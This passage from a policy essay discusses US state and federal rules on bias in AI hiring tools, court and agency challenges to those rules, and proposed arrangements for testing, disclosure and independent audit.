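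Separate employment rules from California's Civil Rights Council, in force since October 2025, encourage such testing. Under these rules, a discrimination claim or defence can draw on evidence of whether a company tested for bias, how recently, and how thoroughly. The rules set no passing score, but a company that chose not to test would have to explain that choice in court.

Mills also reports that California enacted another law, SB 813, in 2026. The bill's first version would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI systems and given certified developers a defence against some injury claims. Such a certificate can encourage outside review, but if it also protected companies from discrimination claims, approval to sell would start to replace liability.

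Connecticut's law has applied since 1 October 2026. According to Mills, it requires employers that announce mass layoffs to disclose whether AI was involved. The law also rules out AI as a defence against discrimination claims, so in Connecticut, as in Colorado, liability does not depend on whether anyone judged the tool good enough to use.

### Federal attempts to override the states

The federal government has challenged the states' power to regulate this risk. In December 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14365. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the order told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain how federal law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". The order named Colorado's 2024 law as an example.

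Elon Musk's company xAI brought the first direct challenge to Colorado's AI discrimination law when it sued on 9 April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) describes the case as a contest between developers' free speech and rules against algorithmic discrimination. The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit on 24 April. It argued that making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, much as the Office of Legal Counsel later argued about Title VII. It also objected to the law's exemption for discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress historic discrimination.

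The department had a good argument against the exemption, which allowed for some groups what the law forbade for others. Its broader argument goes too far, because a company can reduce a disparity without treating people differently by sex. For example, it can tell the assistant to ignore career breaks, which changes how the assistant treats everyone who has taken one. The replacement law contains neither the duty nor the exemption, so most of the department's complaint no longer applies in Colorado.

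In July the FTC proposed a policy statement based on a different theory. The agency argued that a company may be deceiving its users if it distorts its system's outputs to pursue undisclosed ideological objectives, and that federal law overrides state law where the two conflict. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and its co-signatories replied that the proposal cites no documented case of a consumer deceived because a company complied with a state AI law. They added that language models predict words and are not designed to provide the truth. In their view, the theory could make it deceptive to fix a tenant-screening program that approves white applicants and rejects similar Black applicants.

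The Electronic Frontier Foundation and two other digital rights groups objected that the FTC would become the judge of which outputs are accurate enough, in violation of the First Amendment (EFF, 2026). EFF also argued that the agency can't override state laws that Congress has left in place. xAI has also invoked free speech, but against a state's rules.

The FTC is right that hidden steering may mislead users, for example when an image generator secretly rewrites their requests, as Gemini was reportedly instructed to do. But this concern hardly applies to the recruitment assistant if the software company tells employers how it corrects the ranking. A correction also does not necessarily make the outputs less accurate. In the earlier comparison of four versions, the prompt about career breaks reduced the disparity without increasing the number of suitable applicants missed.

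Congress could override state laws more securely, and members of both houses have drafted bills to do so. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a House draft. It would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks and would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

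A single national rule would spare the software company from following different definitions in Colorado and California and give applicants the same protection everywhere. The case for overriding the states depends on what replaces their rules. The House draft's duties concern catastrophes, so they would not address a skewed shortlist. Its ban on state rules might leave Colorado's duties on employers in place, since using a tool is different from developing a model, but companies could argue that the ban covers the documentation duties on developers. The Senate's duty of care could replace the one Colorado abandoned if it covered discrimination, but courts would again have to decide how much care is enough.

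### Ways to divide the decision

No candidate can decide alone how much risk is tolerable, but several arrangements would divide the decision among them. These arrangements differ in how much they would require of the software company.

| Arrangement | Who sets the limit | What the software company would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's judgement, as in the AI Act | The company | Set criteria, test against them and keep records for the authorities |
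| Notice and liability, as in Colorado | Nobody beforehand; courts afterwards | Tell employers about known risks and updates |
| Disclosure by default | The company, under public scrutiny | Run a minimum set of tests and publish the results and criteria |
| Legal floor with outside review | Lawmakers for the floor, the company above it | Meet the floor, publish stricter criteria with reasons, and let outsiders repeat the tests |
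| Prior approval | A regulator | Submit results and wait before each release |

Prior approval offers applicants the most protection before a release, but it would slow corrections. If the company found that a new prompt removed a penalty for career breaks, it might have to keep selling the old version for months while the regulator reviewed the new one. The regulator could exempt small changes, but even a one-sentence change to a prompt can introduce bias.

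Disclosure costs much less, but New York City's law shows how easily companies can avoid it. Since July 2023, employers there have had to commission an independent annual bias audit of certain automated hiring tools and publish the selection rates and ratios by sex and ethnicity. The law sets no passing score. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. The others weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. A disclosure rule for the recruitment assistant should therefore apply to every tool that ranks applicants, however the employer describes its role.

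A legal minimum combined with published criteria and outside review seems the most workable arrangement for hiring. The law could require providers to remove any effect of a protected characteristic that they feasibly can, and to run tests large enough to detect a gap of a given size. Detecting a small gap takes thousands of paired CVs, but that is practical when testing software. Beyond the legal minimum, the provider would publish and explain its limits for harms such as garbled CVs, and a panel that includes affected groups could challenge them. An applicant could still sue even if the provider met the legal minimum and the panel approved its limits.

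Small providers would find it harder than large ones to test for bias, so the authorities could supply shared test material. They could keep part of it secret to stop companies from tuning their products to the test.

The outside reviewer should not depend on the company for its next contract. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) shows why, using an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Other auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central pool and knew that some of their readings would be rechecked. They reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. The software company could likewise pay into a pool and have the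 authority assign the reviewer.
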